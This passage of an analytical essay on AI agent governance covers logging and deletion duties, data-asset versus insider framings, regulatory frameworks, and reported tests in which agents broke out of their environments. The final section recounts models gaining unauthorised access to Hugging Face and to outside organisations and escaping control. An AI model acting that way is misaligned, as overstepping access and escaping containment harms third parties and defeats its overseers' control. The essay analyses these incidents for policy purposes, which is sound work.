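Even then, Article 12 would not specify exactly what the retailer must record. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act describes the purpose of the logs but doesn't list what they must contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues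 that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and poor oversight. That is a reasonable reading of the article's purpose, but its wording doesn't establish whether ordinary logs are enough. Technical standards may make the requirements more specific, and Zhao notes that a European standard on logging was awaiting approval in September 2026.

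### Keeping logs and deleting them

A detailed action record also contains a lot of personal data. The record of the kettle refund includes the customer's email, her order and the agent's note, so a later erasure request may cover it. The GDPR's exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims don't justify keeping every conversation in case someone sues.

A court can override deletion, as happened in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. OpenAI normally erased ChatGPT conversations within 30 days after a user deleted them. The publishers were concerned that this would destroy evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. The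 general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs already saved under the order.

The parties also disputed who could read the logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case and proposed to search for the relevant ones itself. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules adequately protected users' privacy.

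The publishers had a fair argument for the full sample, because OpenAI would otherwise have chosen the evidence against itself. But the people in those conversations weren't parties to the case, and removing their names doesn't always conceal their identities. A customer who describes her burned hand, her street and her employer may be recognisable to anyone who knows her. The orders also show that a company can't unconditionally promise to delete stored data, since a court may order it to stop deleting before the scheduled date.

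The retailer can reduce this conflict by logging less. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that an action record be "tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy", with access and retention that depend on each reader's role. An auditor may need the policy version and the agent's permissions, while a customer should see only the actions that concern her. For most refunds, the retailer can log an email's ID number and leave its text in the mailbox, where the usual retention rules apply.

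Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, so the retailer can store the customer's text separately and put only its hash in the log. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain. A plain hash of something short, such as an address, offers little protection, because someone could hash every address in the town and look for a match. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, keeping that value with the text and deleting both together. Afterwards it can still prove that the agent read an email before paying the refund, but not that the email contained a false claim about a manager. It should therefore settle any dispute about the refund before it deletes the email.

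## The argument that treating AI systems as data assets misleads oversight

Suppose the retailer's board receives a quarterly report on the support agent. Every data source has a lineage record, no deletion request is overdue, the agent's permissions match its role and the logs have no gaps. A director might reasonably conclude that the agent is under control. The case against treating AI systems as data assets is that this conclusion doesn't follow, and that such a report makes it tempting. The argument has three premises:

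1. Overseers check the object that their framework describes.
2. The data framework describes what an organisation holds and who can reach it.
3. Much of the harm from agents depends on what they do.

If all three are true, a system can pass every data check and still do harm, and the people overseeing it may not notice. Darapaneni and colleagues come close to this argument when they observe that the standard definitions of data governance are about assets. But their own definition keeps the core of the standard ones and extends it to information that systems infer, remember and act on.

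The premises about data and actions are enough to show that harm is possible. To show that the framework misleads anyone, the argument also needs the premise that overseers treat a pass as evidence about harms the checks don't cover. A fire certificate is no evidence that a restaurant's food is safe, but it rarely misleads diners, because they know that hygiene inspections are separate.

### A backlog and a spreadsheet

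Two invented cases at the retailer test the premises. In the first, a manager tells the support agent to clear a backlog of 300 complaints by Friday. The agent apologises to each customer, offers a voucher and closes the complaint. Forty of the complaints describe kettles that overheated. Nobody told the agent to pass these to the product safety team, and it doesn't. A month later, another kettle from the same batch starts a fire in a customer's kitchen.

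All four data controls worked. The lineage record traces each reply to a real complaint and the current voucher policy. No deletion was due. The agent had permission to read complaints, send replies and close cases, and the log lists all 300 closures. But the retailer had no rule requiring a safety officer to see a complaint about heat, smoke or injury before an agent could close it.

The backlog therefore supports the premises about data and actions. Whether the board's clean data report misled anyone depends on the retailer's other checks. The report does little damage if the safety team reads every new complaint anyway, but it contributed to the fire if the board cancelled that routine because the report looked good.

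There is some evidence that overseers miss what they aren't looking for. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic found its models' unauthorised access to other organisations only when it searched old test transcripts for it. But nothing suggests that a data framework caused Anthropic to miss the access earlier. The narrower claim, that people who manage AI as data overlook its actions, is plausible but rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of auditors the same agent and different checklists.

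In the other case, the retailer gives office staff an assistant that searches shared folders. Two years ago, someone moved a salary spreadsheet into a folder that the whole company can open. A clerk asks the assistant what pay rise she could reasonably request, and it replies with her colleagues' salaries.

The correct access tier on the spreadsheet would have prevented this harm, which depended on what the assistant could read. A rule limiting the assistant's actions probably wouldn't have, because the assistant's job is to answer colleagues' questions. Software that tracks secrecy labels would also have allowed the reply, since the spreadsheet's label let everyone at the company read it.

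An auditor who checked only actions would have missed the spreadsheet. The argument therefore shows that data checks are incomplete, but it doesn't show that they are the wrong place to start.

### The case for starting with data

Another good reason to start with data is that the retailer's agent acts through systems that hold data. A refund adds a row to a payments table, and closing a complaint changes a field from "open" to "closed". The payment system can enforce refund limits on both clerks and agents. Similarly, the complaints database could block anyone from closing a complaint about smoke unless the record includes a safety officer's approval. On this view, action control is another kind of data rule, and the database is the best place to enforce it because the agent can't change the database's rules.

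This is a strong argument about where to enforce rules, but it doesn't help the retailer decide which rules it needs. Someone reviewing lineage, deletion, permissions and logs would have no particular reason to think of requiring a safety officer's approval unless they considered what might happen if the agent closed the wrong complaint.

Enforcement at the database also works only for databases the retailer controls. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents whose main tool is a computer with a browser. The retailer cannot set rules in the databases behind other organisations' websites that such an agent visits.

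Data protection also has regulators with real powers, and they have achieved results that few AI-specific regulators can match. In 2020, according to Darapaneni and colleagues, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined British Airways £20 million over a breach that affected about 430,000 customers. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued a temporary order against ChatGPT. Darapaneni and colleagues describe it as the first regulator to apply purpose-limitation rules, which restrict data to the purposes an organisation collected it for, to a generative AI service. More recently, Ireland's regulator secured commitments on training with private messages, and in the US the FTC has made companies destroy models built on misused data.

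Data protection law covers what organisations do with personal data as well as what they hold. Ireland's Data Protection Commission defines processing as "doing something with the personal data", and its examples include using, disclosing and erasing as well as storing. Between 2021 and 2025, it supervised AI products through a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that let it influence designs before launch. The premise about holdings therefore describes the four controls fairly but is too narrow for data protection law.

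The law's main limit is that it covers only personal data. The customer whose kitchen caught fire has no complaint about how the retailer used her data. An agent that deleted every product code in the warehouse system could stop all deliveries without touching anyone's personal data.

Another possibility is that most AI failures result from ordinary neglect. Wallace, in *AI governance*, argues that AI is "exposing the governance gaps that were always there", and gives the example of an engineer who labels a dataset "asdf" late on a Friday. He directs data and AI governance at Adobe, which sells software for managing customer data, so he has an interest in the subject, and he offers experience rather than figures. He mainly recommends that governance staff join the meetings where teams design products. That isn't a data control, although someone at such a meeting might well have asked what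 the agent would do with a complaint about smoke.

IMDA partly agrees. It calls the risks of agents familiar, because agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models, but adds that these risks can appear in new ways. For example, an agent may misread a request and make a plan that contradicts it.

The incidents so far also partly support the neglect explanation. Replit could have separated its customer's live database from the development one, and the Medicare portal had a conventional security flaw. Darapaneni and colleagues map three chains of failure in which the control that could have interrupted the harm lies at a different stage from the harm. A data control may therefore be able to prevent a harmful action. But a few incidents can't establish what causes most failures, and an old control can be easy to neglect because nobody expected an agent to need it.

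### Insiders, employees and products

If calling AI systems "data assets" draws attention away from what they do, another description might work better. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be controlled by an attacker. According to The Next Web, he also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model during a task.

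Describing an agent as an insider avoids the main fault of the data framing, because insiders are expected to act. Companies also have plenty of experience limiting what one insider can do alone. But insider-risk programmes mostly protect a company from people who make costly errors or act against its interests. The agent that closed 300 complaints did what its manager asked and stayed within its permissions, and the person it harmed was a customer. A security team looking for suspicious insiders would have had no reason to investigate it.

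Describing the agent as an employee can also hide who is responsible for it. The retailer can discipline a clerk, and a court may hold her liable, but neither can do the same to an agent. If the organisation chart lists the agent as a member of the support team, the manager may blame the agent for the closed complaints.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. They distinguish the technical ability to stop a system from institutional control, which requires people with the information, authority, independence and time to use that ability. They also want those people to be accountable for failing to act. A developer's rule that its model must never resist shutdown does not settle who can shut the model down or who decides to do so.

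They propose that any claim of control should include a name, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested under independent observation. The retailer might report that its head of support has had authority to halt the agent since 1 March, that staff challenged 30 of its standing instructions and changed six, and that an outside auditor watched her test the stop mechanism in May. This is much better evidence of control than a list of the agent's permissions. Naming someone could also make that person a scapegoat, so the researchers want the record to include who supplied the evidence and who objected.

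Treating a model as a product places responsibility on the company that makes it, which usually knows the most about it and can change it. But the retailer alters the product after buying it. A model that is harmless when it drafts replies may be dangerous once the retailer connects it to the payment system, and the developer may never learn of the connection. Product rules also tend to apply only from the moment of sale, but a model can do harm before then, during testing.

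### What official frameworks regulate

Singapore's framework is the most direct attempt to govern agents' actions. IMDA updated it in June 2026, after more than 60 companies gave feedback on the first version. It distinguishes an agent's action space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how freely it can choose the way it pursues a goal). An agent that can close complaints has a larger action space than one that can only read them. It has less autonomy if a person approves each closure than if a manager reviews its work afterwards.

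IMDA advises organisations to assess both, along with whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. The framework still includes access controls, alongside automated checks and human approvals. IMDA also suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond.

If the retailer had followed this advice, it would have considered the effects of closing complaints before it launched the agent. It might still have made the wrong decision, because closing a complaint looks easy to reverse when a clerk can reopen it in seconds. Leaving the complaints closed led to the fire. The framework is also voluntary guidance.

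In the US, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) takes two related documents as a sign that existing frameworks weren't built for autonomous systems: a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. Both documents sought comments and didn't set requirements. NIST also planned sessions to hear from organisations in finance, health care and education, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Access control has traditionally covered identity and authorisation, so starting there suggests that NIST expects to adapt existing controls rather than replace them.

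The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that agents aren't a separate category, so the rules for systems and for models both apply to them. For high-risk systems, data governance and human oversight are separate duties. Article 10 covers the quality of the data that developers use to train and test a system. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. A provider that met every data requirement would still have to meet the oversight requirement, so the Act avoids the mistake of overseeing AI systems as if they were only data assets.

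However, most AI systems fall outside those duties. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The high-risk rules also don't apply yet.

The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Under them, a model's agentic abilities, namely its autonomy and use of tools, can help determine whether it counts as posing a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

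| Framework | What it mainly regulates | Binding? | Would it have helped with the kettle complaints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Processing of personal data | Yes | Hardly, because the harm didn't come from misuse of anyone's data |
| Singapore's framework | Agents' actions and autonomy | No | Yes, if the retailer had recognised the risk of closing complaints |
| NIST's agent initiative | Agents' security, identity and authorisation | No | Probably not, because the agent had authority to close them |
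| AI Act, high-risk rules | Systems, with separate duties for data and oversight | From December 2027 | Probably not, because customer support isn't a listed use |
| AI Act, model rules | General-purpose models | Yes | Not directly, because the duties fall on the model's developer |

### Agents that left their test environments

The European Commission is now examining how far the AI Act's rules for models cover the actions of agents. Its inquiries concern tests in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

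Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October the European Commission also convened the Act's panel of independent scientists to discuss models that had escaped control. These officials asked about more than the data the companies held, which counts against a strict version of the premise that overseers check only what their framework describes. But they asked after the companies had disclosed the breaches.

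On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiries could become formal proceedings in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies. Its procedure for such cases has been in force since 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the procedure lets companies see the case file and respond in writing to preliminary findings.

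Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes, exempts research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as the company putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

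The wording favours Scannell for a model that nobody has yet released or used, because the exemption depends on timing and doesn't mention effects. The virus comparison is a good reason for a law to cover escapes, but it doesn't show that any provision of this one does. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That might help the Commission, though it would be odd to call an accidental escape such a test.

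Alternatively, some of the models may already have been in service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that a developer can put a system into service by using it internally, because the Act's definition includes supply "for own use in the Union". Testing before that point would be exempt, but later use generally wouldn't. If OpenAI's staff were already using the models for other work, the Act might have applied to those models before the cybersecurity test began. OpenAI could answer that any such use took place outside the EU. The paper also treats the status of internal use as an open question.

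The Act separately exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this exemption by analogy with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, a small model studied to understand its workings would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model that its developer plans to sell would not. An agent that has reached another company's servers would not qualify either, because it is not under controlled conditions.

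The Commission may be able to avoid both exemptions. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The violation would be the company's inadequate assessment, so the Commission wouldn't have to show that an escape put the agent into service. This looks like the most promising route for a model the company has since released, but it would be much harder to use against one that never leaves the laboratory.

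Computer crime law applies more directly to what the agents did, regardless of whether a model counts as data, an insider or a product. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Liability under such laws usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that no human directed the agents' individual steps.
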